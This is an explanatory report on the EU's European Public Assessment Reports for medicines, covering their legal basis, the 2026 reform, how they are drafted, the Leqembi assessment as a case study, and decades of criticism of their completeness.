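# European Public Assessment Reports: what they contain, how good they are, and what they suggest for frontier AI

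## What a European Public Assessment Report is and the law that requires it

A European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) is the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) published account of its assessment of a medicine. EMA is the European Union body that assesses medicines for sale across the EU. The report sets out the evidence the company submitted, the experts' view of that evidence, and their reasons for recommending or rejecting the medicine. EMA removes commercially confidential material before publication and adds a summary for the public. It publishes a report for every application that ends in an authorisation or a refusal, according to EUPATI's *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR)*, a course text for patients who want to know how medicines reach the market.

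In 2025 EMA recommended 104 medicines for human use, 38 of them with an active substance new to the EU. *European Medicines Agency EMA 2025 annual report*, a notice from ESWI, a group of influenza scientists, gives these figures from EMA's own annual report. At that rate the agency has to publish roughly a hundred new reports a year. For many of these medicines, the EPAR is the fullest public account of the evidence written by anyone outside the company.

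### From application to decision

The EU has more than one route to a marketing authorisation, the legal permission to sell a medicine. In the centralised procedure, a company applies once to EMA, and a single decision covers every member state. EU law requires this route for several groups of products, including biotechnology medicines, gene and cell therapies, medicines for rare diseases, and new substances against cancer, HIV or diabetes. Companies with other innovative products may choose it. Most generics and many medicines based on older substances go through national agencies instead.

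The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) is responsible for scientific judgement inside EMA. Each member state nominates one member and one alternate, and most of these nominees work for a national medicines agency. EMA's staff in Amsterdam coordinate the work, but teams in the national agencies do most of the assessing. For each application, the CHMP appoints one member as Rapporteur, whose national agency leads the assessment, and another as Co-Rapporteur, whose team provides a second view.

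The committee has 210 days from a valid application to adopt its opinion. By about day 80 the Rapporteur's team circulates a first assessment report. By day 120 the committee uses that report and other members' comments to draw up a list of questions for the company. The clock then stops, often for months, while the company prepares its answers, and restarts at day 121. Around day 180 the committee may send a second, shorter list of outstanding issues or invite the company to explain itself in person, and by day 210 it adopts its opinion. Because of the stops, the whole process commonly takes a year or more. For a medicine of major public health interest, the company can request an accelerated assessment, with a limit of 150 days.

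The CHMP looks for consensus and votes if it cannot find one. A company that disagrees with the opinion has 15 days to ask for a re-examination and 60 days from the opinion to give its grounds, after which the committee has another 60 days to respond. The re-examination covers only the points the company raises and uses only data the committee already had.

A medicine with a favourable opinion still needs a decision from the European Commission, the EU's executive, before anyone can sell it. EMA sends the Commission the opinion and a report describing the assessment and the reasons for its conclusions. The Commission then has 67 days to draft a decision, consult a standing committee of member-state representatives, and adopt a final decision that binds the whole Union. It very rarely departs from the opinion, and must explain any difference in detail. The Commission therefore makes the legal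 decision, but almost always on the basis of the CHMP's reasoning, which the EPAR makes public.

### From a report on request to a duty to publish

A weaker form of this duty dates from the law that created the agency, Council Regulation (EEC) No 2309/93, adopted in July 1993. The agency, then called the European Agency for the Evaluation of Medicinal Products, opened in London in 1995. Article 12(4) required it to make its assessment report available "upon request from any interested person", along with the reasons for a favourable opinion, after deleting commercially confidential information. A member of the public therefore had to know that the report existed and ask for it. In practice the agency went further and put its reports on its website from the early years.

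The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) made this practice an obligation. It replaced the 1993 regulation and entered into force on 20 May 2004, but its rules on authorising human medicines applied only from 20 November 2005. Article 13(3), which EUPATI reproduces in full, covers public reports in three sentences. Most of the later argument about EPARs concerns what these sentences require and what they leave open.

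EMA must publish the report "immediately", but the article sets no deadline in days. Because the article covers authorisations already granted, the natural date to count from is that of the Commission's decision, not the CHMP's opinion some weeks earlier. A later section uses publication records to examine how long EMA actually takes.

Article 13(3) requires the agency to publish the assessment report "drawn up by the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use", minus the confidential parts. This report supports the committee's opinion. Publishing it is a stronger requirement than writing a statement for outsiders afterwards, in whatever terms the agency liked.

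EMA must also publish the reasons for the opinion, but the wording covers only reasons "in favour of granting authorisation", though EMA's practice is broader. Article 12(3) separately requires EMA to publish refusals and the reasons for them. Under Article 11, a company that withdraws its application before the CHMP has given an opinion must tell EMA why, and EMA must publish that explanation and, "if available", the assessment report. If the company withdraws early, there may be no finished report to publish.

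Regulation 726/2004 exempts "any information of a commercially confidential nature" from publication but does not define the phrase. EMA and the national agencies defined it in joint guidance in 2012 as information that is not already public and whose disclosure could undermine its owner's economic interest or competitive position. The standard example is manufacturing know-how, such as how a company purifies a protein or which supplier it uses for an ingredient. The guidance treats clinical trial results as generally not confidential. Companies have contested that view in court. In January 2020, in cases that PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health had brought against EMA, the EU Court of Justice ruled that study reports in an authorisation file are not generally presumed confidential. A company has to show how disclosing specific passages would harm it. Those cases were about requests for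 access to documents, not EPARs, but both involve the same idea of commercial confidentiality.

Before EMA publishes an EPAR, the company proposes deletions and EMA decides which to accept. Readers usually cannot judge whether a deletion was justified, because they would need to see the deleted text.

The last two sentences of Article 13(3) require a summary "written in a manner that is understandable to the public", with a section on the medicine's conditions of use. The 1993 provision had no such requirement. EMA now meets it with a short document it calls the medicine overview.

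Article 13(3) does not list what the full report must contain, set a standard for how thoroughly the CHMP must explain its reasons, or assign anyone to check the published version against the file. EMA could claim that a report complied whether it gave the reasons in one paragraph or in forty pages. EMA's templates and habits largely determine what an EPAR contains today.

National agencies have a matching duty under Article 21(4) of Directive 2001/83/EC. They must publish their assessment reports "without delay", with their reasons and the same kind of summary, but without confidential information. These are called Public Assessment Reports. A medicine that does not go through EMA usually reaches several countries by the mutual recognition or decentralised procedure, in which one country, the reference member state, leads the assessment and the others rely on it. For these reports, EUPATI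 directs readers to the product index of the Heads of Medicines Agencies, the network of national regulators, or to the national agency's own website.

### The law of December 2026

A new regulation is about to replace Regulation 726/2004. The Commission proposed an overhaul of EU medicines law in April 2023. According to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*, the European Parliament adopted its position in April 2024, the Council, which represents the member-state governments, adopted its own in June 2025, and the two reached a political agreement on 11 December 2025. The governments adopted the package in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (2026), and Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November.

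The EU published the two new laws in its Official Journal on 3 December: Regulation (EU) 2026/2648, which governs EMA and the centralised procedure, and Directive (EU) 2026/2649. Both enter into force on 23 December 2026, and most provisions apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a research network for children's medicines. Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026) lists the few parts that apply at once: controlled test environments for novel products, an incentive voucher for new antimicrobials, measures against shortages, and international cooperation. None of these affects assessment reports, so Article 13(3) should continue to govern them for about two more years.

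Its successor is Article 16(3) in the Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), the final compromise text of 24 February. Pharmaceutical Online's *The EU Overhauls Pharma Laws* reports that the Council published a later, almost final version on 18 September, so article numbers and wording in the Official Journal may differ from the February text.

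| Element | Article 13(3), Regulation 726/2004 | Article 16(3), compromise text of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | "Immediately" | "Immediately" |
| Document | Assessment report drawn up by the CHMP | Assessment report; no reference to the CHMP |
| Reasons | Reasons for an opinion in favour of authorisation | The same, plus the justification for any authorisation on a special legal basis |
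| Deletions | Any commercially confidential information | The same |
| Public summary | Understandable to the public, with a section on conditions of use | The same |
| Environment | No requirement | Summary of the company's environmental studies and their results, and EMA's assessment |
| Antimicrobials | No requirement | Information from the application on antimicrobials, and other obligations on the company |

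The core wording is almost unchanged. EMA must still publish the report at once, give its reasons, delete confidential information and write a summary the public can understand. The text still sets no deadline in days and does not list what the scientific part must contain.

Of the additions, the one on justification matters most to readers who want to know how strong the evidence was. It covers three kinds of authorisation for which the CHMP accepts less evidence than usual, and it requires the published report to explain why. The Commission can grant a conditional authorisation before comprehensive clinical data exist, if the benefit of having the medicine now outweighs the risk from the missing data. It can grant an authorisation in exceptional circumstances if the company has shown that it cannot provide comprehensive data at all. It can also grant a temporary authorisation for a public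 health emergency. EPARs for conditional authorisations already discuss the justification, so the change may be small in practice, but the new wording makes it a legal requirement.

The EPAR would also have to include a summary of the environmental risk studies that the company submitted and their results, along with EMA's assessment of them.

Dropping the words "drawn up by the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use" probably changes little. Another article of the Council of the European Union's text still requires EMA to send the Commission a report describing the committee's assessment, and recital 16 keeps the committee exclusively responsible for opinions on human medicines. But on a strict reading, the new sentence ties the published document less firmly to the committee's own report than the old one does.

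The compromise text is inconsistent about what is to be published. Recital 13a, part of the preamble, refers to publishing "a summary of the European assessment report" and a summary of the environmental assessment, but does not mention the full report. Article 16(3) requires publication of the full report. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the duty to publish the full report should stand, though a company that wanted less disclosure could still cite the recital.

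Other changes affect which documents will exist to be published. Under the new rules, a company cannot withdraw its application after the CHMP gives its opinion. Article 11 of the present regulation covers only withdrawals before the opinion and contains no such bar. An unfavourable opinion would therefore lead to a formal refusal, which EMA must make public with reasons, unless a re-examination reversed the opinion. The CHMP also gains the power to end an assessment early if it finds, within 90 days of validation, that the data are too poor or immature to complete it. It must first summarise the deficiencies in writing and give the company time to fix them. If the company fails to do so, the application counts as withdrawn. The text does not make clear whether EMA must then publish the summary of deficiencies, which might be the most informative document in the file.

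A new provision also covers surrogate endpoints, which are measures such as tumour shrinkage that stand in for outcomes patients care about, such as longer life. If it is substantially uncertain whether the surrogate predicts the real outcome, the opinion may include an obligation on the company to substantiate the clinical benefit after authorisation. EMA must disseminate these conditions where relevant, along with any deadlines the Commission sets. Readers of a future EPAR would then have specific obligations to hold the company to.

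The reform cuts the limit for the CHMP's opinion from 210 to 180 days, while the accelerated limit stays at 150. Several of the steps after the opinion shorten from 15 days to 12. EMA's committees for human medicines shrink from five to two, the CHMP and the committee that monitors drug safety, according to Europa Press. Recital 10 of the Council of the European Union's text also makes the centralised procedure compulsory for medicines with a new active substance in general, not only for those that treat listed diseases. EMA would then have to publish reports on some medicines that national agencies can handle today. National teams would have a month less for the assessment on which each report is based, and nobody will know before 2029 or so whether the written reasoning suffers.

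### Why it matters who writes the report

Companies also write about their medicines, at far greater length than EMA does. For each trial, a company produces a clinical study report, often thousands of pages long. It also sponsors journal articles and issues press releases. It drafts the summary of product characteristics (the official information for doctors) and the package leaflet for patients, and the regulator corrects and approves both. Any of these documents may be accurate, but the company decides which trials to send to a journal and which results to put first, and it earns money if the reader is impressed.

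The company must give the CHMP everything that the law lists, whether or not it favours the product, and under the new regulation it is explicitly responsible for the accuracy and completeness of what it sends. If the committee finds a gap, it can pause the assessment deadline and demand more information. It can also ask an official laboratory to test the product and require an inspection of the factory. The Council of the European Union's text adds an express power to consider evidence that EMA has from other sources, independently of the company's file.

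Unlike a trial report, an EPAR also has to justify a decision about one product, so it must compare trials with each other, weigh benefits against harms, and explain why the remaining doubts did or did not prevent approval. If the assessors thought that a company had chosen a weak comparator or relied on a subgroup with favourable results, an outsider might be able to read about it in the EPAR. The company has little reason to publish such criticism of its own work.

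The regulator is still not a neutral observer. Nearly all the data in an EPAR come from the company, and the CHMP runs no trials to check them. Recital 15 of the compromise text states that most of EMA's funding comes from fees, and also that the agency is a public authority whose impartiality needs safeguarding. Recital 14a states that in fields such as rare diseases there are few experts, and many of them take part in industry research. It therefore allows experts with competing interests to offer observations before an assessment is final, but excludes them from the discussion and the decision.

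A less obvious limit is that the regulator is explaining its own decision and has a reputation to protect. By the time an EPAR appears, EMA has recommended the medicine and the Commission has authorised it. EMA's independence from the seller is very valuable, but it could still report every trial result correctly while saying little about the objections that came closest to changing the outcome.

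## How the report is written and what it contains

An EPAR starts as an internal working document. Once the assessment is over, EMA removes some parts of the report that the assessors have been revising, often for more than a year, and publishes the rest. The template for that report, EMA's *CHMP assessment report* (2025), includes instructions on who writes each part and what must be removed before publication.

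### From the first draft to the published text

On day 10 of the procedure, EMA staff place a copy of the template on a shared site with the administrative details filled in. The Rapporteur's team adds its assessment by day 80, and the Co-Rapporteur's team adds its own by day 82. A Rapporteur from EMA's drug safety committee adds the part on managing risks by day 94. EMA stores a copy at each milestone and sends one to the company when the procedure requires it. Everyone revises the same file until the CHMP adopts the final version, which EMA uses to prepare the EPAR.

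The teams also write longer, separate reports on quality, non-clinical and clinical data. The shared file includes the conclusions of those reports but much less factual detail. The teams are instructed to concentrate on data that affect the benefit-risk balance, the product information or the risk management plan, and they need not report everything the company submitted. The assessors may therefore have seen a trial or an endpoint that the EPAR does not mention.

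EUPATI's *EU Regulatory procedures for a marketing authorisation (MA)* describes the two teams as preparing their reports independently. In the benefit-risk part of the shared file, they are independent mainly in their judgements. The Rapporteur describes the main effects and the studies behind them, and the Co-Rapporteur adds to this description only to disagree or to fill a major gap. Each team then writes its own judgement in a separate box, and by day 120 they merge the two judgements into one position for the committee. Readers of the EPAR cannot tell from the merged text whether the two teams first disagreed.

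The day 120 draft also contains the committee's questions to the company. Assessors divide them into major objections, which block authorisation unless the company resolves them, and other concerns. They mark whether each answer could affect the benefit-risk balance, the product information or the EPAR itself. A list of outstanding issues later replaces these questions, and EMA deletes both the questions and the list from the final EPAR. *Strategy for communicating benefit-risk decisions* (Leong, Salek and Walker, 2014) similarly described the EPAR as an extract from a fuller report that would have included the company's responses to EMA's queries.

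Assessors also shorten the list of uncertainties in the benefit-risk part. They remove doubts about the benefits once the company's answers have resolved them, which is reasonable. But they also remove doubts that are not fully resolved but are "no longer being pursued". A doctor or a health system might still want to know about those. The earlier discussion of the trials may mention them, but the instructions do not guarantee it.

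EMA has a fair argument for not publishing every draft. In a question-and-answer document from EFPIA, the European drug industry association, the agency explains that only the final report gives the CHMP's opinion, and that early versions often dwell on gaps that the company later fills. But readers could use the early versions to see which objections came closest to stopping the medicine. When a company withdraws its application, EMA publishes the last report that the CHMP adopted, even if it was an intermediate one. Unresolved objections may therefore be easier to find for a withdrawn medicine than for an authorised one.

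The last step is redaction, in which EMA rules on the deletions the company proposes. Replying to comments on draft rules for these deletions, EMA said that judging confidentiality was its own responsibility and that it had no legal obligation to consult the industry. Newer joint guidance from EMA and the national agencies (EMA 2024) follows the structure of the company's application and identifies the confidential and personal information in each part.

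Before the CHMP adopts the report, the assessors and EMA condense the data, merge the two teams' views and drop the questions. EMA (2025) says it then redacts only commercially confidential information. That may be accurate, but the earlier editing probably removes more of the argument than the redaction does.

### The company's part in the text

Barbui and colleagues (2011) claimed that the EPAR is "written in agreement with the industry". If that were literally true, the EPAR would lose much of its value as an account by someone other than the seller.

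EMA's documents support part of the claim. The company supplies the data, proposes deletions, receives drafts and answers the committee's questions. It may also write some of the assessment report. EMA's *Rapporteur day 80 critical assessment report*, the template for the longer clinical report, includes guidance for companies that agree to "pre-fill the factual sections". Assessors can copy text from the clinical report into the shared file, so a company's description of its own trial could reach the public with few changes.

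The company has no veto, however. The assessors write the discussion and judgements, the CHMP adopts the report, and EMA decides what to delete. Assessors also highlight confidential information from third parties so EMA can remove it before the company sees the draft.

EMA's *Assessment report Leqembi* (2024) contains both the company's arguments and the regulator's reasoning. Leqembi is the brand name of lecanemab, Eisai's Alzheimer's medicine. The CHMP first recommended refusing it but, after Eisai asked for a re-examination, recommended it for a narrower group of patients. Nearly 130 of the report's 342 pages reproduce Eisai's submissions for the re-examination, under a heading that identifies them as the company's. The report also gives the full reasoning for the refusal that Eisai contested.

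"In agreement" is therefore too strong a description of the current rules. The company contributes to the text and comments on it, but the committee controls the conclusions. These rules are newer than the article, so EMA may have worked differently in 2011. Templates also can't show how often assessors soften a sentence after hearing from the company.

### The documents on the web page

EMA uses "EPAR" for a set of documents on a medicine's web page, though people often use it to mean only the long scientific report. Different people draft these documents, so it matters which one a reader opens.

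| Document | Who drafts it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine overview | EMA | Explains to the public why the EU authorised the medicine |
| Summary of product characteristics | Company; regulator approves | Tells health professionals how to use the medicine |
| Package leaflet and labelling | Company; regulator approves | Tells patients how to use the medicine |
| Public assessment report (the full report) | Rapporteurs' teams and EMA staff; CHMP adopts | Sets out the evidence and the reasons for the opinion |
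| Summary of opinion | EMA | Announces the CHMP's recommendation |
| Risk management plan | Company; regulator assesses | Lists important risks, missing information and planned measures |

EMA publishes the risk management plan on the same page as the EPAR. The page also lists the authorised presentations, such as strengths and pack sizes. For a medicine for a rare disease, EMA adds a report on whether the product still qualifies for rare-disease status. After a refusal, a question-and-answer document replaces the medicine overview. The company's clinical study reports appear on a separate EMA website. They are published about two months after the Commission's decision, according to EMA's guide, compared with about two weeks for the EPAR.

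The overview and the product information are available in all official EU languages. EMA publishes the summary of opinion on the Friday after the committee's meeting, well before the other documents, so early news coverage has to rely on a short text that gives little of the reasoning.

### The full report, part by part

The Leqembi report has the same main parts as the 2025 template but uses a slightly older layout, in which the final opinion comes later.

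The opening part covers who assessed the medicine, when, and what advice the company had received beforehand. The CHMP advised Eisai on lecanemab several times from 2013 onwards, including in 2022 on changes to the main study. EMA convened an expert group in March 2024, annulled that step after a judgment of the EU Court of Justice, and convened experts again in June. The list of procedural steps dates two of them to October 2024, but their place in the list shows that they happened in October 2023, so even simple facts in an EPAR can need checking.

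The quality section assesses whether the company can make the product to the same standard every time. It covers ingredients, manufacturing, purity and shelf life. For Leqembi, this section is about ten pages long and often vague where a competitor would want detail. For example, the assessors note that Eisai has defined its batch size, but they don't give the figure. Some of the committee's questions can still be seen in the published text. The same section mentions a major objection to Eisai's claim that lecanemab was a new active substance, which the company resolved.

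The non-clinical part covers laboratory and animal studies of how the medicine acts, how an animal's body processes it, and whether there are signs that it is toxic, causes cancer or harms a pregnancy. These studies help assessors decide which dangers to look for in people.

The clinical part takes up most of a typical report on a new medicine. It begins with how the human body handles the drug and how the company chose the dose. The efficacy section then addresses whether the medicine works, how well and for whom. It describes the main study's participants, treatments, endpoints, sample size, randomisation, blinding, statistical methods and results, much as a journal article would. A separate discussion gives the assessors' view of the design and findings. A reader short of time will usually learn more from this discussion than from the results before it.

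The safety section describes the harms the medicine causes, how often they occur and how severe they are. It reports how many people took the medicine and for how long, then covers side effects, deaths, other serious events and patients who stopped treatment. The length of follow-up matters because an 18-month trial cannot reveal a harm that takes five years to appear.

The risk management section sets out what the company must do about these harms after authorisation and how it will collect the missing data. The measures can include ordinary warnings, special training for doctors or a new study.

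The benefit-risk part explains why the committee reached its opinion. *Benefit/risk assessment of medicinal products* (Kouroumalis, 2019), a set of slides by an EMA official, starts from the definition in EU law, which is an evaluation of a medicine's positive therapeutic effects in relation to its risks. Assessors first describe the disease and the existing treatments. They then state the main benefits and the doubts about them, and do the same for the harms. They judge how important each effect is and whether the benefits outweigh the risks only after these steps. The instructions forbid value judgements in the factual sections, so phrases such as "convincingly shown" should not appear there.

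The recommendation specifies which patients the committee supports the medicine for and what conditions the company must meet. Any divergent opinions follow in an appendix, with the names of the members who signed them. The 2025 template adds a half-page executive summary at the front, which gives the majority's position but does not discuss the dissent, so someone who reads only the summary could miss that the committee was split.

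### The effects table

Near the end of the benefit-risk part, assessors condense the case into an effects table. Each row covers one benefit or harm. The columns give:

- the effect, with a short definition and its unit
- the result with the medicine
- the result with the comparator, such as a placebo
- the strength of the evidence and the main uncertainties
- the source, usually a named study

A table should list fewer than ten effects, ideally fewer than seven, in order of importance. It may contain only what the assessors have discussed elsewhere.

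The table fills a gap that Leong and colleagues found in 2014. They compared the report formats of four regulators (EMA and its counterparts in the US, Canada and Australia) with a template for documenting benefit-risk decisions. None of the four formats had an explicit list of benefits and harms, a way to weight them, or a visual display of the outcome. The effects table, which was part of the CHMP's template by 2019 according to Kouroumalis, supplies the list but still has no column for weights. Under the instructions, assessors should quantify trade-offs "if possible", but a written judgement is enough. Readers can see in the table how large each effect is, but have to look in the text for how much the committee thought it mattered.

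The limit on rows also gives the assessors a lot of influence over what the table shows. They decide which harms to include, and whether to count every case of a harm or only those with symptoms. The Leqembi report has two effects tables, one from the refusal and one from the re-examination, which differ in which cases they count.

### The case of Leqembi

Lecanemab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Eisai applied in January 2023 to sell it for early Alzheimer's, meaning mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. The evidence of benefit came mainly from one trial, Study 301, which compared lecanemab with a placebo in about 1,800 people over 18 months.

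The primary endpoint was CDR-SB, a score that measures memory, thinking and daily functioning. It runs from 0 to 18, with higher scores meaning greater impairment, as EMA (2024) explained in its public notice of the refusal. Both groups got worse, but the average score rose less with lecanemab (1.21 points) than with placebo (1.66 points), a difference of 0.45.

The assessors thought that figure probably overstated the effect, because of how the company's main analysis handled patients who stopped treatment. A more conservative analysis gave a difference of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.62). EMA also asked for a worst-case analysis, which assigned the worst outcome to patients who dropped out and reduced the difference to 0.25.

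All these results favoured lecanemab, but the committee also had to decide whether patients would notice the difference. Its expert group put the smallest difference that matters to a patient at about one point for mild cognitive impairment and one to two points for mild dementia. The experts all agreed that the benefit was not clinically meaningful, and the patient representatives at the meeting shared that view.

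The main harm was a set of changes on brain scans called amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA). ARIA-E is swelling or a build-up of fluid, and ARIA-H is small bleeds or deposits left by bleeding. Most cases caused no symptoms, but a few patients had seizures or larger brain haemorrhages. The risk depended strongly on how many copies of the ApoE4 gene variant a patient carried. Among patients on lecanemab, ARIA-E occurred in 5.4% of those with no copies, 10.9% with one and 32.6% with two.

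In July 2024 the CHMP recommended refusal by consensus, because the small benefit did not outweigh these risks. The re-examination had a new Rapporteur and Co-Rapporteur, and Eisai excluded patients with two copies of the variant from its proposed indication. These patients made up 141 of the 898 people who had taken lecanemab in the trial. Eisai supported the change with new analyses of the remaining patients, not a new trial. In November the committee recommended authorisation for this smaller group.

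The two effects tables show what changed. Each cell below gives the result for lecanemab first and placebo second.

| Effect over 18 months | July 2024: all patients | November 2024: no copies or one copy of ApoE4 |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening on CDR-SB, in points | 1.21 / 1.66 | 1.15 / 1.73 |
| Worsening on a cognitive test (ADAS-Cog14), in points | Not in table | 4.39 / 5.90 |
| Loss of daily functioning (ADCS MCI-ADL), in points | Not in table | 3.87 / 5.81 |
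| ARIA-E, all cases | 12.6% / 1.7% | Not in table |
| ARIA-E with symptoms | Not in table | 1.6% / 0% |
| ARIA-H | 17.3% / 9.0% | 12.9% / 6.8% |
| Larger brain haemorrhage, in patients | 6 / 1 | 4 / 2 |
| Seizures with ARIA | 0.003 / 0.001 per patient-year | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Comment on the CDR-SB result | Effect "of small magnitude" | Post hoc analysis of a restricted population |

The second table is more favourable to the medicine partly because the patients were at lower risk, and partly because the assessors chose different rows. They replaced the row for all cases of ARIA-E with one for only the cases that caused symptoms. They also added two measures of benefit, both legitimate endpoints that had been available in July. The overall rate of ARIA-E in the smaller group, 8.9% against 1.3% with placebo, is in the text but not in the table.

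The CDR-SB row is also inconsistent, because its two scores differ by 0.58 but the table gives the difference as 0.535, with a confidence interval from 0.293 to 0.778. The scores probably come from the company's main analysis and the difference from the more conservative one, but the table does not explain the mismatch.

Even the higher figure is well short of the one-point threshold. The committee's reading of the evidence changed most. In July it treated the single main trial as a weakness, because an earlier trial had missed its primary endpoint and patients who lost more amyloid did not clearly do better. In November it wrote that there was no strict need for a second trial, because the way the medicine works was biologically plausible and the earlier trial was supportive overall. It also described the experts' threshold, against which it had measured the benefit in July, as a matter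 of ongoing debate.

In November, the committee also gave weight to an estimate that lecanemab delays decline by about six months. A few pages earlier, the same report warns that this estimate assumes a steady rate of decline, and that nobody knows whether the assumption holds. The EPAR is valuable here because it contains both passages, but EMA does not explain step by step why the committee gave weight to the estimate despite the warning.

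The final benefit-risk section states plainly what remained unknown. The comparison with placebo ended at 18 months, so estimates for longer treatment depended on a separate group of untreated patients, and much data was missing. The committee did not know how long patients should take the medicine, whether repeated ARIA does lasting damage, or what the extra loss of brain volume in treated patients meant. Three people died with ARIA or a brain haemorrhage in the extension of the trial, when everyone received lecanemab. All three had been taking drugs against blood clots, and one carried no copies of ApoE4, so the restriction would not have excluded that person.

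The committee attached several conditions in response. Doctors must test patients for the gene variant and scan their brains before and during treatment, and they may not start treatment in anyone taking anticoagulants. Every patient must enter a controlled access programme, and Eisai must run a safety study covering all patients treated in the EU. The Commission later asked the CHMP whether new safety information since November required a new opinion. The committee replied that it did not, according to EMA (2025), and the Commission authorised Leqembi on 15 April 2025. The assessment report is dated 14 November 2024, so it does not cover that exchange.

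The last pages of the report contain a divergent opinion, signed by sixteen committee members who opposed the authorisation. The recommendation records a majority decision but gives no vote count. The signatories argued that the benefit in the smaller group was much the same as in the full trial population and still of uncertain value to patients. About 17% of the smaller group had some form of ARIA, and the signatories did not believe that the conditions could fully prevent deaths. They also pointed out that a safety study of treated patients alone would be hard to interpret. The signatories included three of the four people who had led the work, namely the Rapporteur and Co-Rapporteur of the first assessment and the Rapporteur of the re-examination.

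## Expert reviews and audits of what the reports leave out

The dispute over Leqembi gave the assessors unusual reason to explain themselves, so its report is a poor guide to other EPARs. Since 1998, journal editors and academics have examined groups of EPARs to see what they usually tell readers. Some were expert reviewers, who read a few reports closely and gave an overall judgement. This approach can catch contradictions that no checklist anticipates. Others audited a larger set, often every report on one kind of medicine, by checking each against a list of items, such as how the company randomised patients or how precise the result was. Audits produce counts that someone else can repeat.

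### The drug bulletins' complaints

In 1998 the International Society of Drug Bulletins (ISDB), a network of journals that advise doctors and pharmacists independently of the industry, reviewed nine EPARs from 1996 and 1997. *Verbraucherschutz bei der Arzneimittelzulassung in Europa* (2001), an article in the German member journal Der Arzneimittelbrief, summarises the findings. The reviewers thought the reports were confusing even for specialists. They often could not tell where a figure came from, because references were missing or inadequate. Some sections had too much detail, while others lacked important information. The society suggested many specific improvements and asked the agency to use one format for every EPAR.

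The same year, the *BMJ* ran an editorial called "The European Medicines Evaluation Agency: open to criticism". Fernand Sauer, the agency's executive director, replied in the agency's *An open letter to the Editor of the British Medical Journal* (1998). He called the EPAR the key reform that had come with the new agency and conceded that such a radical idea was "bound to be difficult to implement". He also fairly pointed out that most national regulators published no assessment reports at all, which the editorial had acknowledged. He promised a public response to the nine-report review by the end of the year. The other steps he listed, such as a right of appeal for people refused a document, did not affect what assessors wrote in an EPAR.

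According to Der Arzneimittelbrief, senior staff agreed to the uniform format in December 1998. When the society looked again in November 2000, every report had the same eight sections, but the reviewers still found serious faults. Sections of the same report sometimes contradicted each other. Some sections existed in several versions, often with no sign of which was valid, and the agency's email updates did not match its website. Some updated reports listed wider approved uses for a medicine without explaining the change.

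The German journal's evidence doesn't support its suspicion that the agency wanted to mislead readers. The journal pointed out that industry paid 60% of the agency's running costs, but poor document control at a young agency would explain the mismatched versions and unnumbered pages. The unexplained changes to approved uses are more serious, because an EPAR is supposed to explain why a use was approved.

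In an October 2004 comment on the agency's plans for patient information, the French bulletin Prescrire said the reports had barely improved since the two reviews. It said the clinical section was far from complete in every report, and the section on side effects varied widely in quality. Readers learned almost nothing about the experts' questions and misgivings, and nothing about members who disagreed. The reports also did not compare medicines with existing treatments, although the bulletin accepted that the law did not require this.

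The law adopted that year placed what Prescrire described as unprecedented transparency obligations on medicines agencies. Prescrire still had to send the agency 81 requests for information between 2005 and 2008. Some were for EPARs that the agency was late in posting. Others were for the full committee reports behind parts of an EPAR, because the public information was sketchy, particularly on major changes to a medicine's listed side effects.

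Nine reports are a small sample, and the bulletins were campaigning for more openness when they judged how open the reports were. Neither journal gives counts, so readers can't tell how many of the nine reports had a given fault. But the complaints were specific enough for later researchers to test.

### Votes, dissent and the committee's doubts

A second group of critics wanted to know how the agency's human medicines committee had reached its decision. Garattini and Bertelé had worked with the committee for more than seven years up to 2004, one as a member and the other as an expert adviser. In *Europe's opportunity to open up drug regulation* (2010), they objected that the EPAR did not give the minority's reasons when the committee was split, or reflect the critical issues that members had discussed. It also left out the two Rapporteurs' initial reports and the company's answers to the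 committee's questions. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made minority statements and the minutes of its advisory committees available.

Barbui, Baschirotto and Cipriani (2011) write in *EMA must improve the quality of its clinical trial reports* that other critics also asked for the decisions of other licensing bodies. EMA has since fully or partly met some of these demands.

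| What the critics asked for | Position now |
|---|---|
| Whether the committee was split | Disclosed, though the Leqembi report gives no vote count |
| The minority's reasons | Published in an appendix, with the members' names |
| The Rapporteurs' first reports | Not published for authorised medicines |
| The committee's questions and the company's answers | Question lists deleted; some traces remain in the text |
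| The company's own trial reports | Published on a separate EMA website |
| A public register of trials | Available as the EU Clinical Trials Register |
| Other regulators' decisions | No main section of the report covers them |

Assessment reports had begun to disclose split votes by 2010. Prescrire noted in its 2010 review that the report on vinflunine, a medicine for bladder cancer, disclosed that the committee had approved it by a majority with many dissenters. Garattini and Bertelé's comparison with the FDA, published the same year, lists minority statements as unavailable in Europe, but their direct experience of the committee had ended six years earlier, and practice may have been changing as they wrote.

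Divergent opinions are less helpful when the committee had grave doubts at day 120 but then reached a consensus. No minority is left to explain those doubts, so readers depend on whatever the assessors kept in the discussion. The Rapporteurs' first reports would fill that gap. Garattini and Bertelé wanted them published because they would clarify how the committee reached its final decision. EMA objects that early drafts focus on problems the company later solves, but that is a better reason to label the drafts clearly than to withhold them once the decision is final.

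They argued for publishing trial data because patients take part in trials without payment, companies draw on publicly funded science, and national health services guarantee much of the market. Companies answered that disclosure would help competitors and reduce the money available for new medicines. The two authors accepted this for manufacturing methods but not for the results of toxicology studies and clinical trials, which they thought were unlikely to matter to a competitor. EMA's later guidance on confidentiality makes much the same distinction.

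### Trial results that readers cannot rebuild

Barbui and colleagues, at a psychiatric research centre in Verona, examined how EPARs describe phase III trials, the large late-stage trials on which an authorisation usually rests. They concluded that the agency documented the results poorly and inconsistently. They argued that better reporting would make EPARs more useful to doctors, researchers and consumers, and proposed a standard table for trial results. They were surprised that, as they saw it, nobody had criticised the quality of the information already in the reports, but drug bulletins had been complaining about it since 1998.

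EMA said it welcomed the criticism, according to the trade press article *EMA’s Pott welcomes panning of under par EPARs* in Scrip. It had less reason to be defensive than the headline suggests, because it had already been revising its template for more than a year.

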